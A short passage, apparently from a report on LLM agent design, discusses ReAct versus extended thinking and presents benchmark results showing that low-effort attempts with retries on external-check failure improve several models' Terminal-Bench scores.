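For ReAct, the closest evidence is Anthropic's advice to use extended thinking instead of its "think" tool in most cases. This suggests built-in reasoning can replace many of ReAct's thoughts, but the agent still needs actions and observations to find out a hotel's rules.

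Retries have a stronger case. In DecompGym, one retry was enough to fix most of the recent models' failures, with or without a reflection.

Sun and colleagues tested retrying without reflection. The agent tried each task at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only if the first attempt failed an external check.

| Terminal-Bench | Always highest effort | Low effort, then a retry if needed | Change in cost |
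|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The other five models also solved more tasks this way, but four of them cost more. The retrying agent gets up to two attempts and the other agent only one, so part of the improvement comes from having another chance. The improvement also depends on the external check. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than with a level chosen at random.
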